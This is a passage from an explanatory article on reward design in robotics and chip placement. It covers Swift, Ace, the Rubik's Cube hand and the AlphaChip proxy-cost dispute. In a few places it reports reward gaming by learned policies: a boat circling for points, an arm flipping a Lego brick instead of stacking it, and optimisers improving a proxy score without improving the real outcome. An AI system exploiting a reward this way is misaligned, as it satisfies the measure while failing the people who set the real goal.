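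The other seven terms describe how the robot should move. Simulated motors don't wear out, so without the penalties on torque, acceleration and jerky commands, a policy could cross the terrain with a shaky gait that would ruin a real robot. Rudin and colleagues included the air-time term largely because longer steps look better. They have no separate term for slipping feet.

The weights are hard to compare because the units differ. The torque weight is very small, but it multiplies the sum of the squared torques. Twelve motors at 20 newton-metres each give a sum of 4,800, which reduces the reward by about 0.1 a second, a tenth of the maximum reward for speed tracking. The collision penalty is tiny, at 0.01 a second for ten simultaneous contacts.

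A rule outside the table deals with serious falls. If the robot's body hits something, the attempt ends and the robot loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. Attempts also end after 20 seconds, so a robot that is walking well when time runs out stops earning too. The researchers corrected for this by adding an estimate of the reward the robot would have earned if it had continued, which raised the total reward by roughly 10% to 20% without changing any of the nine terms.

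### When the weights are wrong

Rudin and colleagues did not publish a test in which they removed the reward terms one by one, but they described how the policy behaved before they tuned the weights. It always learned to trot, but it often dragged a leg or held its body unreasonably high or low. No term in the table directly penalizes either fault. Adjusting the weights eventually produced a gait they could use on the physical robot.

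The researchers had to change the rewards for other robots. They reduced the torque penalties for the Unitree A1, which weighs a quarter as much as ANYmal. Cassie, a two-legged robot, did not learn a walking gait until they added a reward for standing on one foot.

Under this formula, too large a torque penalty could train a robot to stand still. If the command is to walk at 0.5 metres per second, a robot that stands still earns 0.37 a second for speed tracking and one that walks perfectly earns 1, a difference of 0.63. If walking adds 4,800 to the sum of squared torques, the penalty at the published weight is about 0.1, well below that gain. With the torque weight multiplied by ten, the penalty is 0.96 and the best policy is to stand still. At a command of 1 metre per second, walking would still earn slightly more than standing still, so the same mistake could produce a robot that walks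 when given fast commands but not slow ones.

Errors of this kind are easy to see and quick to fix when a training run takes 20 minutes, because a designer can try dozens of weightings in a day. Eureka automates this trial and error with a language model (a later section covers how well it works).

### From the laboratory to commercial robots

Walking on four legs is the clearest case of a learned robot skill that has reached customers. Tang and colleagues' 2024 survey lists it among the areas where reinforcement learning has produced mature solutions. ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics had reported using reinforcement learning in their robots' control systems for uses such as industrial inspection, delivery and rescue. These reports come from the companies themselves and don't show how much of the robots' reliability comes from the learned part.

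Much of the progress the survey describes had little to do with rewards. One common technique, privileged learning, trains a first policy with exact information about the terrain that only a simulator can supply. A second policy then learns to reproduce the first one's behaviour from realistic sensor data. Other advances came from better models of motors, longer sensor histories and training on more varied ground. In city driving, by comparison, learned policies were still confined to simulation or tightly restricted field tests.

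The published evidence for humanoid robots is thinner, even though the robots have become much more agile. In *AnyBody* (2026), a policy transferred directly from simulation made a physical Unitree G1 walk three metres forward as an operator moved a single target point for its torso. *Learning Human-Like Badminton Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a harder transfer, to the PM01 robot, whose arms have only five joints each and lack a human wrist's range of motion. The robot compensated by turning its whole body, at one point rotating its back partly towards the net to make room for the swing. The researchers tested each skill ten times on the hardware and saw distinct changes from the simulated behaviour. Ten trials in a controlled setting show that transfer is possible, but they give little indication of how often it would fail in a sports hall.

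### Swift: racing drones against champions

In drone racing, pilots wear headsets that show the view from a camera on a small four-rotor aircraft and steer it through a series of gates at over 100 km/h. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, built an autonomous racer called Swift that used only the sensors and computer on board. Its reward at each step had four parts:

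r = r(progress) + r(perception) + r(command) − r(crash)

The progress term is proportional to how much closer the drone has come to the centre of the next gate since the previous step. A drone that moves away from the gate loses what it gained, so it can't collect points by circling the way the CoastRunners boat did. The command term favours smooth control. If the drone hits a gate or leaves the permitted area, the crash term subtracts 5 and the attempt ends.

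The perception term is highest when the camera points straight at the next gate. Facing the gate doesn't make the drone faster, but it helps the drone estimate its own position accurately. A drone with a bad estimate can crash, so the designers used the reward to compensate for this weakness in the sensors. Even so, Swift turned to face the next gate later than the human pilots did, and seemed to rely on other cues during some manoeuvres.

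Training took 50 minutes with 100 simulated drones. The researchers did not randomise the physics. They flew the first policy around the real track three times, for about 50 seconds in all, and recorded how the drone's sensors and movements differed from the simulator's predictions. They then added those errors to the simulator and trained the policy further, for a fifth as many steps as before.

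Swift completed the track in simulated tests with realistic errors in either sensing or physics. Neither a policy trained with domain randomisation nor a traditional controller following a precomputed path finished a single lap, although the traditional controller had been the fastest under ideal conditions. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not entirely fair, because only Swift had learned from real flights. When they gave the other methods the same data on sensor errors, those methods improved, but only Swift completed the track reliably.

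Swift then raced three human champions, who had a week to practise on the track.

| Opponent | Title | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 2019 Drone Racing League world champion | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | Two-time MultiGP International Open World Cup champion | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | Three-time Swiss champion | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against human champions and set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human. That win rate puts it at the champions' level, but 25 races are too few to show that it was better.

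Swift lost four races by colliding with the opponent, four by hitting a gate and only two by being slower. The collisions suggest a gap between the reward and the objective. A drone wins by finishing ahead of its opponent, but Swift's reward did not take the opponent into account, and its policy received no information about it. Swift always flew for the fastest expected time, taking the same risks even with a comfortable lead, when human pilots slow down. Adding a term for the opponent to the reward might have helped, but only together with sensors that could detect the opponent and a simulator that could model one.

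Some of Swift's advantages did not come from learning. It responded in about 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and left the starting podium 120 milliseconds earlier. It also measured its own acceleration with an onboard sensor. The human pilots had a faster camera feed, at 120 frames a second to Swift's 30, and could carry on after a crash, which Swift had never learned to do. A change in lighting could cause Swift's gate detector to fail. In a commentary summarised in Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots*, the robotics researcher Guido de Croon said that to win in any environment, such a system would also have to handle wind, less clearly marked gates and other drones.

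The same three pilots had also lost time trials to another learned policy, which had near-perfect position data from cameras around the arena. The paper on those trials, *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), attributes the advantage of reinforcement learning over traditional control to the objective. A traditional system plans a path and keeps correcting towards it, even when a different line would now be faster. A policy with a simple reward for progress through the gates isn't tied to a planned path, so it can take the faster line.

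Racing is still harder for autonomous drones without external tracking equipment. *On Your Own* (2025) reports that in an arena with no such equipment, a human pilot beat an autonomous drone, finishing in 5.04 seconds to the drone's 5.60.

### Ace: a table tennis robot that couldn't train on winning

Unlike Swift, which could ignore its opponent for most of a race, a table tennis robot has to respond to its opponent constantly, because every ball it receives depends on what the opponent has just done. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* reports that an earlier robot from Google DeepMind reached amateur level, winning 13 of 29 matches against people it had not played before. *Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes Sony's robot Ace, the first to compete with much stronger players under official rules.

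Dürr and colleagues trained Ace on single shots, with the simulated balls drawn from data on real play. The obvious reward, +1 for winning a point, would have required a simulated opponent that played like a human, and nobody had one. AlphaStar, which was rewarded for winning games, could practise against copies of itself because the game supplied everything else it needed. If two simulated Aces had played each other, they might have developed a style of play that no person uses.

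Each attempt began as the opponent's ball flew towards the robot and ended once Ace had hit or missed it. The reward depended on whether Ace missed the ball, hit it without returning it legally, or returned it legally. For some policies, the reward for a successful return also depended on how close the ball landed to a chosen spot and how much spin it carried. The designers varied those two requirements to produce a range of shots, and a separate program picked among the trained policies during a match.

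Ace relied on a planner rather than the reward for safety. Before every movement, the planner checked that the robot could still come to rest without striking itself or the table. If the robot couldn't, it carried out the last stopping movement already known to be safe. Instead of learning to serve from the reward, Ace used serves that a search program had generated in simulation. Expert players selected the ones that were difficult enough on the real robot.

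In April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players, who had each trained intensively for more than ten years. It lost both its matches against professionals, winning one game out of seven. Ace's winning shots were no faster on average than its other successful returns, whereas the humans won points with noticeably faster shots. Ace won by returning the ball until the other player missed, which is roughly what one would expect from a reward for good returns.

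A year later, Ace was beating professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that between February and April 2026 it beat seven of eight professional opponents at least once, including Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world, and Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals. Sony AI published these results on its own site, and five of the nine sessions were internal tests without outside umpires, though the matches against Kihara and Hirano had them. Hirano guessed that Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, whose harder shots could get through its defence.

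Between the two years, the designers added a reward for moving early to a place from which Ace could hit freely, because professionals hit the ball so hard that Ace had too little time to react. They also enlarged the neural networks, fitted stronger motors, improved the simulated physics and added shots from matches with better players to the training data. Nobody has published a test that separates the effects of these changes. The need for new shots is also a limit, since Ace can prepare for professional play only after somebody has recorded professionals playing.

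### The Rubik's Cube hand

For its best-known robotics project, OpenAI trained a human-like robot hand to turn and flip a Rubik's Cube until it was solved. An existing program, the Kociemba solver, worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy only carried out the moves. The title of the paper by Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, can therefore give the wrong impression of what the hand learned. The policy either turned the top face by 90 degrees or flipped the whole cube to bring a different face to the top. This was much harder than working out the moves, because the hand had to use its five fingers without dropping the cube.

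The policy's reward at each step was the reduction in distance between the cube's state and the next subgoal, with a bonus of 5 for reaching the subgoal and a penalty of 20 for dropping the cube.

Most of the effort went into transferring the policy from simulation to the real hand. Akkaya and colleagues measured how the real hand's joints moved and adjusted the simulated hand to match, which improved performance significantly. They also automated domain randomisation. Training started in a single fixed simulation, and the program widened the range of properties such as friction and cube size whenever the policy performed well at the edge of the current range. They therefore did not have to guess in advance how much variation the policy could handle.

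The policy had a memory, and there were signs that it used it to adapt. It had no information at first about how slippery a particular cube was, but its early movements provided some, and its later movements changed accordingly. The researchers argue that a policy trained in increasingly varied simulations has to learn to do this, because no fixed way of moving the fingers works in all of them.

On the physical hand, the policy solved scrambles needing 15 face turns in 60% of trials, and the hardest scrambles, which need 26, in 20%. There were only ten trials, so both figures are rough. Small errors add up in a long task. If every turn succeeded independently with the same probability, a 20% success rate over 26 turns would mean each one worked about 94% of the time.

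Tracking the cube and the hand also required special equipment. Three cameras tracked the cube's position, and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. The angle of each face was hard to judge from camera images, so the researchers rebuilt a commercial cube with internal sensors that measured the angles to within about five degrees. The success rates above come from trials with this cube, and ordinary objects in a kitchen or warehouse don't contain such sensors.

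### When a robot can't tell whether it has succeeded

A walking robot's own sensors can measure its performance fairly well, because they detect its speed and whether it has fallen over. For a robot that handles objects, success depends on things outside its body, such as whether a plug is fully in its socket or a shirt is folded. A simulator can supply that information during training, but cloth, cables and tight-fitting parts are difficult to simulate. This gives designers a reason to train on the real machine, where the reward has to come from sensors.

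Exact measurements don't guarantee a good reward either. In 2017 Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. According to a later DeepMind post on reward failures, one version of the reward measured the height of the red brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching the brick. The simulator measured this height correctly, but the arm learned to turn the brick upside down on the table, which raises the bottom face as much as stacking does and is much easier.

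One alternative is to learn from examples what success looks like. HIL-SERL, a method that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024, trains policies directly on a physical arm. People first collect camera images of the task finished and unfinished, and use them to train a classifier to tell the two apart. As the robot trains, it receives a reward of 1 when the classifier labels the task finished and 0 otherwise.

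A reward this sparse would normally require far too many attempts on real hardware. HIL-SERL deals with this by having a person give some demonstrations at the start and take over when the arm gets into trouble. The corrections become training data, and the person steps in less often as the policy improves. On tasks such as pushing a memory module into a computer's circuit board, the robots reached near-perfect success after roughly one to two and a half hours of training. The classifier is still a proxy, and a policy could in principle find an arrangement that only looks finished from the camera's position. A person watching every session will probably notice this, a safeguard that is missing when 4,096 robots are trained in simulation.

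Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, applied a related approach to longer household and workplace tasks in November 2025. Its model π*0.6 had learned from human demonstrations to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but it was slow and made mistakes. The company then let it attempt the tasks on real robots. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure and sometimes corrected the model. The reward was −1 for every step until the task was done, with a large penalty for failing.

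A second network learned from these records to predict how far the robot was from finishing. If an action brought the robot closer to finishing than the network had predicted, the training program marked that action as good, so the robot could learn from individual actions even though each attempt had only one label. Physical Intelligence reported that this more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The company chose the tasks and took the measurements itself. The reward required no sensor in the coffee or the cloth, but a person had to check the result of every attempt.

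## Chip placement: Google's result and the attempts to reproduce it

Software can measure the quality of a chip layout without a robot, a camera or a human judge, by completing the design and calculating its wiring, power and speed. But one full evaluation can take hours or days, far too long for a program that learns by trial and error. Google's researchers therefore trained their program on a quick estimate, the proxy cost, and reported in *Nature* in 2021 that its layouts matched or beat those of human experts. Other researchers have disputed the result ever since. The dispute involves two separate questions: whether reinforcement learning is good at lowering the proxy cost, and whether a lower proxy cost means a better chip.

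### Placing macros one at a time

A modern chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core. A block can contain a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. Macros are large ready-made components such as memories, and standard cells are tiny circuits that each perform a simple logical operation. Macro placement means deciding where the macros go. A bad arrangement can lead to long wires, which slow signals and waste power, or to more wires in one area than will fit.

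Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) calculate in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that 1,000 groups of components can be arranged on a grid of 1,000 cells in more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways, compared with about 10³⁶⁰ possible states in the board game Go. Human designers work on a block for weeks or months, repeatedly moving macros and running the design software for up to 72 hours each time.

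Google's method treats the task as a game in which the policy places one macro per turn on a grid that averages about 30 by 30 cells. The largest macros go first, so that there is room for them. At each turn the policy receives the wiring diagram, the positions so far and the next macro, and chooses a grid cell for that macro. A mask blocks any cell where the macro would overlap another or push the local density above 60%. After the last macro, a conventional program places the standard cells, which it has grouped into a few thousand clusters. It treats the wires as springs that pull connected clusters together.

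The reward is 0 on every turn except the last, when it is the negative of the proxy cost:

R = −(wirelength + λ × congestion + γ × density)

The weights λ and γ set how much congestion and density count relative to wirelength. *Nature* gives both as 0.01.

The program estimates wirelength by drawing the smallest rectangle around all the points that a wire must connect and adding its width and height. For points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6), the rectangle covers four columns and six rows, so the estimate is 10. The real wire may take a longer route around obstacles. Congestion is an estimate of how much of the available wiring space the wires use, averaged over the most crowded 10% of the grid. Density measures how tightly the components are packed.

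Mirhoseini and colleagues call the output of commercial design software the "true reward". This output covers power, timing and area as well as the actual wires. They couldn't train on it because the policy needs tens of thousands of examples, and they wanted each score within milliseconds. In slides from 2022, Groeneveld estimated that the method took about one second per attempt and made perhaps 25,000 attempts in six hours, while a commercial tool needed four to eight hours for a single layout. At four hours each, 25,000 evaluations run one after another would take more than 11 years.

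The reward comes only at the end, but every completed layout gets a graded score, so the policy can learn by comparing even bad layouts. The method therefore avoids the sparse-reward problem that kept DQN from learning Montezuma's Revenge. Scoring a layout also takes little compute. Whether the reward tracks the objective is much less certain.

Google also wanted the policy to carry over experience from one block to the next. In a first stage, called pre-training, it trained the policy for 48 hours on 20 blocks of its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). It then trained the policy further on each new block. *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Goldie and Mirhoseini, 2020) reports that a pre-trained policy produced better layouts, as measured by the proxy cost, after 12 hours on a new block than one without pre-training did after 24.

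### The results in *Nature*

The main test covered five TPU blocks that the policy had not seen in pre-training. Mirhoseini and colleagues compared the policy's layouts with the human designs from the previous TPU and with RePlAce, an academic program that spreads components as if they were electric charges repelling each other. They then ran commercial software on the layouts, so the reported results are closer to the true measures than the proxy cost is.

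Timing is measured by negative slack, the amount by which a signal misses the deadline set by the chip's clock. Worst negative slack is the biggest miss, and total negative slack is the sum of the misses across the block. The *Nature* paper prints both as positive numbers, so lower is better throughout this table.

| Block | Worst negative slack in picoseconds, human / RL | Total negative slack in nanoseconds, human / RL | Wirelength in metres, human / RL |
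|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 51.12 / 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170.0 | 62.92 / 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 20.74 / 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 29.16 / 28.50 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 | 37.99 / 36.59 |

According to the paper's abstract, the learned layouts are "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". This claim holds well for worst negative slack, where the learned layouts were better on all five blocks, and roughly for wirelength. It is harder to defend for total negative slack, where the human layouts were better on three blocks, two of them by a wide margin. The paper's standard was whether a layout was good enough to go on to the next design stage, and both the human and the learned layouts met it.

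The other advantage was speed, with under six hours of training per block compared with months of human work. Such figures can be imprecise. In slides from 2021, Goldie and Mirhoseini describe a TPU block on which Google's policy used 55.42 metres of wire and a human expert 57.07, and they give the policy's time as 24 hours. The *Nature* paper gives the same wirelengths but a time of six hours.

RePlAce finished in under an hour on one processor, but Mirhoseini and colleagues judged its layouts for three of the five blocks unusable because they missed the timing limits or had too much congestion.

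The comparison that caused most of the later argument was with simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s that involves no learning. It starts with some layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost and sometimes keeps one that raises it, with probability

exp(−increase in cost / t)

where t is a "temperature" that falls during the run. If a change raises the cost by 0.001, the method keeps it 37% of the time at t = 0.001 and almost never at t = 0.0001. Early on, this lets the search escape from a mediocre layout that no single change can improve. Annealing can use exactly the same proxy cost as the policy, so comparing the two tests the learning method separately from the reward.

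In Google's test, annealing produced 14.4% more estimated wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than the policy. Google gave annealing 80 runs of 18 hours each, or 2,880 processor-hours, compared with 1,920 for the policy if one graphics processor counts as ten ordinary ones. The policy's total leaves out pre-training, which used another 19,200 by the same conversion. Google can spread that computation over many blocks, but someone designing a single chip can't.

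### The dispute from 2022 to 2024

The first challenge came from inside Google in 2022, when a group of researchers claimed in *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement* that a properly built annealing program beat the *Nature* method. Their annealer had more types of move and better starting layouts, for example with the macros laid in a spiral around the edge of the block.

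Google did not publish the paper. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) say in *That Chip Has Sailed* that an internal committee found that the paper's experiments didn't support its conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts with which the learned method beat the stronger annealer.

Outside researchers needed the code to check Google's result. Google released a version called Circuit Training in January 2022, but others could run and not read two important parts, the proxy cost calculation and the program that places the standard cells. Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, worked out how those parts behaved and tested the method on public designs. In their first report, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), they found, as the internal group had, that annealing and human experts did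 better.

They also found differences between the code and the *Nature* paper, including one in the reward. The code used a weight of 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density, while the paper used 0.01 for each. Weights 50 and 100 times larger would normally make the reward function very different, unless the code also scales the estimates differently. Someone who followed the paper exactly might therefore have trained on a different reward from the one in Google's software.

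Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, then combined the two critical studies in *The False Dawn* (2023). He concluded that Google's method lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and that errors had substantially undermined the integrity of the *Nature* paper. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov's article contains no new data, that he was a co-author of *Stronger Baselines* and did not say so, and that he works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. They call his suspicions of misconduct baseless.

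The main participants in this dispute all had a stake in it. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their own work, and Kahng was a senior author of RePlAce, the program that Google's method outperformed, according to the *Nature* paper. The specific objections are therefore more useful to examine than the reputations of the people involved.

*Nature* opened an investigation in 2023 and published an addendum in September 2024 that left the original claims standing. In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, Google DeepMind announced the addendum, named the method AlphaChip, and released a policy pre-trained on TPU blocks.

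Two months later Goldie and colleagues criticised the San Diego study, mainly for skipping pre-training, which they compared to testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. They also objected that the study used 26 parallel programs to collect experience where the *Nature* paper used 512, and eight graphics processors instead of 16, and that it stopped training before the policy had finished improving on several blocks. They added that the test chips used 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing technology, while Google's work was at 7 nanometres and below, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities.

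These objections are serious. If a method's main advantage is that it learns from earlier chips, a test that gives it no earlier chips to learn from is weak evidence of how well it works.

### New tests with Google's own pre-trained policy

The San Diego group reran the experiments in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025) and addressed most of the objections. They started from Google's released pre-trained policy, raised the number of experience collectors from 26 to 256 and trained for twice as long. They kept eight graphics processors because a follow-up paper by Google's researchers had recommended that set-up. They also added 7-nanometre designs, including the one test block that Google had made public.

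The San Diego group used that block, a small open-source processor called Ariane, to check that they were running the method properly. The results for it in Google's code repository work out to a proxy cost of 0.787. The group reached 0.772 without pre-training and 0.761 with it, so poor training on their part is an unlikely explanation for the other results. Annealing reached 0.750.

The group had meanwhile improved its annealer. The new version runs 80 copies of the search at once. At nine points during the run, the program picks the eight best layouts, and all 80 copies continue from those. A run takes less than 12 hours on a single server.

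The main comparison used three designs: Ariane, with 133 macros; BlackParrot, a four-core processor with 220; and MemPoolGroup, part of a many-core processor, with 324. Cheng and colleagues laid out each design in three manufacturing technologies, making nine cases. They used commercial software to take every layout to the end of wiring, a later stage than the *Nature* results reached.

### How well the policy lowers the proxy cost

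Annealing had the lowest proxy cost of any method in six of the nine cases. In the other three, all versions of MemPoolGroup, the pre-trained policy beat annealing. Some of these wins are too small to mean much. On Ariane at 12 nanometres, for example, annealing scored 0.692 and the policy 0.695. When the group repeated runs on Ariane at 7 nanometres with different random seeds, the scores of both methods had a standard deviation of about 0.01. Annealing still had a lower average cost than a policy trained from scratch, at about 0.93 compared with 0.95.

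The new results also show that Goldie and colleagues were right about pre-training. On the two larger designs, it cut the policy's proxy cost by 8% to 15% wherever training from scratch worked. In two versions of MemPoolGroup, the policy beat annealing only when pre-trained. On an enlarged version of Ariane with 532 macros, only pre-trained policies produced a layout. The 2023 study had therefore understated what the method could do, though not by enough to reverse its main conclusion.

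Annealing reached a lower proxy cost than the policy on the 532-macro design, 0.693 against 0.707, so size alone doesn't explain where the policy does well. Annealing took ten hours on that design, and the policy took 189. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, the policy used about 21,500 processor-hours and annealing about 900, again counting one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones. Training was also unpredictable. In two runs with the same settings, machine and random seed, one policy could learn and the other fail.

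Some of Google's objections still apply. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* notes that Google recommends pre-training on one's own blocks, so an outside team needs a collection of similar designs. Cheng and colleagues tried this with altered copies of Ariane, but the resulting policy did worse than the one Google had released. On MemPoolGroup, pre-training failed when they included more than four altered copies. A chip company with 20 real blocks might do better.

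Google also now recommends a newer program for placing the standard cells. Cheng and colleagues left it out of their main tests because they wanted to evaluate the method described in *Nature*. That was a fair test of the 2021 claim, but it is weaker evidence about the best version of AlphaChip available today.

The group's new tests did not support one of its earlier criticisms. The 2023 study had found that Circuit Training's layouts needed up to 10% less wire when it started from a rough layout made by commercial software, which suggested that the policy was getting help that the *Nature* paper hadn't mentioned. Goldie and colleagues replied that the rough layout was used only to group standard cells into clusters, and that removing it made no difference on a TPU block. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment on a 7-nanometre design with the newer code, they also found no benefit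 from the rough layout.

On present evidence, reinforcement learning lowers the proxy cost about as well as good simulated annealing on some designs and somewhat less well on most, while using many times as much computation. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no group outside Google that had published a successful reproduction of the *Nature* claims. Goldie and colleagues say that a separate team at Google reproduced them before the code came out.

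### BlackParrot: a better reward and a slower chip

All of this concerns the learner. A perfect learner would still produce poor chips if the proxy cost favoured the wrong layouts, and BlackParrot at 45 nanometres is a case where it did. Following advice from Google engineers, Cheng and colleagues used a weight of 1 for wirelength and 0.5 for both density and congestion. For the annealer's layout the calculation is

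0.054 + 0.5 × 0.711 + 0.5 × 0.936 ≈ 0.878

so its reward is −0.878. The table gives the same figures for three other layouts, including one from a commercial placer made by Cadence, together with the results after full wiring. Total negative slack appears here as a negative number, so values closer to zero are better.

| Layout | Estimated wirelength | Density | Congestion | Proxy cost | Actual wire (metres) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) |
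|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.054 | 0.711 | 0.936 | 0.878 | 28.9 | −3,012.8 |
| Pre-trained policy | 0.066 | 0.755 | 1.053 | 0.970 | 33.2 | −1,486.5 |
| Cadence placer | 0.050 | 0.882 | 1.066 | 1.024 | 23.1 | −356.2 |
| Human expert | 0.054 | 1.158 | 1.260 | 1.263 | 25.9 | −321.9 |

From top to bottom, the proxy cost gets worse and the timing gets better at every step. The annealer's layout earned the highest reward, but the total delay of its late signals was more than nine times that of the human expert's layout. In both the annealer's and the policy's layouts, the latest signal was 230 picoseconds late on a 1,300-picosecond clock cycle, compared with 97 picoseconds in the human's.

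The annealer's layout is at least as good as the human's on all three estimates, so it wins under any positive weights. Adjusting the weights for older manufacturing technology, as Goldie and colleagues argue is necessary, would not change that ranking. With the 0.01 weights printed in *Nature*, the same estimates give 0.070 for annealing, 0.078 for the human and 0.084 for the policy, which puts the human ahead of the policy but still behind annealing. To rank the human layout first, the reward would need to measure something else, most obviously timing.

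Even the wirelength estimate is unreliable here. It is the same for the annealer's placement and the human's, although the annealer's finished design needed 12% more wire.

Density and congestion cause a different problem. They matter when a block is so crowded that the wires won't fit, but once everything fits, lowering them further may gain nothing. Cheng and colleagues found that the policy's layouts had better congestion estimates than the human experts' layouts on the large designs, but both sets could be wired with few or no rule violations, so the policy was rewarded for improvements that the finished chip didn't need.

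BlackParrot at 45 nanometres is the clearest example of the nine, but the order isn't always completely reversed. At 7 nanometres, annealing beat the policy on both proxy cost and timing. Still, in all three versions of BlackParrot, the human layout had the highest proxy cost of the three layouts and the best total slack. Human experts, who took less than 12 hours per design, beat the pre-trained policy on the final measures in five of the six cases that used the two larger designs.

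The commercial placer's results support the same conclusion. It produced the shortest actual wiring in eight of the nine cases but did not have the best proxy cost in any of them. Goldie and colleagues had objected that such software came out years after their method and might have built on it. Cheng and colleagues answered that the placer had been available since 2019, and the 2019 version gave similar results on the design they tested.

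Google has contrary evidence from a blind study in May 2020. Goldie and colleagues report that engineers ranked anonymous layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final measures. The learned method beat one commercial placer on 13 blocks and lost on four, and beat another on 15 and lost on one. Licence terms prevent Google from naming the products or publishing a direct comparison, so nobody outside Google can check the result. Both studies may be right, because TPU blocks differ from public processor designs and Google had pre-trained its policy on TPU blocks.

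### How closely the proxy follows the final measures

Single designs can mislead, so Cheng and colleagues also measured the relationship across 30 layouts of Ariane at 7 nanometres, all from policies trained from scratch. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which compares the layouts two at a time:

τ = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked opposite ways) / all pairs

Thirty layouts make 435 pairs. A value of 1 would mean that every pair is in the same order under the proxy cost and the final measure, and 0 would mean that the orders match no more often than by chance.

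| Final measure | Rank correlation with proxy cost | Share of pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Actual wirelength | 0.402 | 70% |
| Power | 0.320 | 66% |
| Total negative slack | 0.090 | 55% |
| Area | 0.058 | 53% |
| Worst negative slack | 0.051 | 53% |

The proxy cost helps somewhat to predict wirelength and power, but it is hardly better than chance at predicting timing. With only 30 layouts, a correlation between about −0.25 and 0.25 could arise by chance even if proxy cost and timing were unrelated, so the timing figures don't establish a relationship.

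Cheng and colleagues included only layouts with a proxy cost below 1.0, which probably lowered these correlations, because cutting off one end of a range usually weakens a correlation. Height, for example, predicts basketball ability fairly well among all adults but much less well among professionals, who are nearly all tall. Goldie and colleagues had made the same complaint about the 2023 study, which used a cutoff of 0.9. They also cite work on another placement program, AutoDMP, in which similar proxy costs did correlate with final measures.

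Across all possible layouts, the proxy cost may well separate terrible ones from decent ones, which an untrained policy needs to get started. But the policy soon learns to avoid terrible layouts, and among the fairly good ones that remain, a lower proxy cost is only weak evidence of better timing. More training or a stronger optimiser then mostly just improves the proxy score (a later section covers general proofs about when this happens).

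Goldie and colleagues reply that weak proxies are common in machine learning and can still work, citing language models, which learn by predicting the next word. The comparison is partly fair, since nobody trains a language model mainly for its next-word score. But developers then train and test those models in other ways before releasing them. The equivalent for a chip would be to use the slow, accurate measures at some point.

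Google did some of this by hand. Mirhoseini and colleagues varied the congestion weight on one block and checked the results with the commercial software. A weight of 0.1 gave the best balance, with better timing than higher or lower values. This is the usual design loop, except that each check takes hours. They could also save many layouts and use the accurate software to choose among them, much as Sony's team picked Sophy's racing policy by tests other than its reward. At four hours per layout, checking 30 layouts would take five days on one machine or four hours on 30 machines.

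### AlphaChip in Google's products

Google's strongest argument is that it uses the method in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues list ten AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium, whose design Google sent for manufacture in October 2022. They list another seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres, and say that the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own products. Markov had suggested that Google might be accepting worse layouts to support its research. Goldie and colleagues call that absurd for a project worth billions of dollars, and say that the TPU engineers were slow to trust the layouts even after these had begun to score better than human ones.

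This is good evidence that AlphaChip can produce layouts fit for manufacture, and none of the San Diego results contradict that. It is weaker evidence for Google's claim that the layouts are "superhuman", because Google hasn't published the designs and the count includes only blocks where the engineers chose AlphaChip's version. It also doesn't show that reinforcement learning was necessary, since simulated annealing with the same proxy cost might have done as well on those blocks. For the TPU described in *Nature*, Google ran simulated annealing on the policy's finished layouts, which shortened the wires by about 1% on average. It later replaced that step with a faster one.

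The reward's flaws also matter much less when Google uses the method in products, because engineers run each layout through commercial software that measures its real timing before the chip is manufactured. A layout like the annealer's for BlackParrot would fail that check, and Google would lose some computing time. The proxy cost can therefore be useful to a company that checks every layout this way, even if it predicts timing poorly.

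## What has been proved about reward functions

In chip placement, engineers can run slow, accurate software to check whether a layout with a high proxy reward is actually good. Most fields have no such check, and individual failures don't show how general a problem is. Researchers have therefore tried to prove which objectives a reward function can express, which extra rewards are safe to add, and when a higher proxy reward means a worse outcome.

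Most of the proofs concern Markov decision processes with a finite number of states and actions. They also usually assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state.

### Objectives that no reward can express

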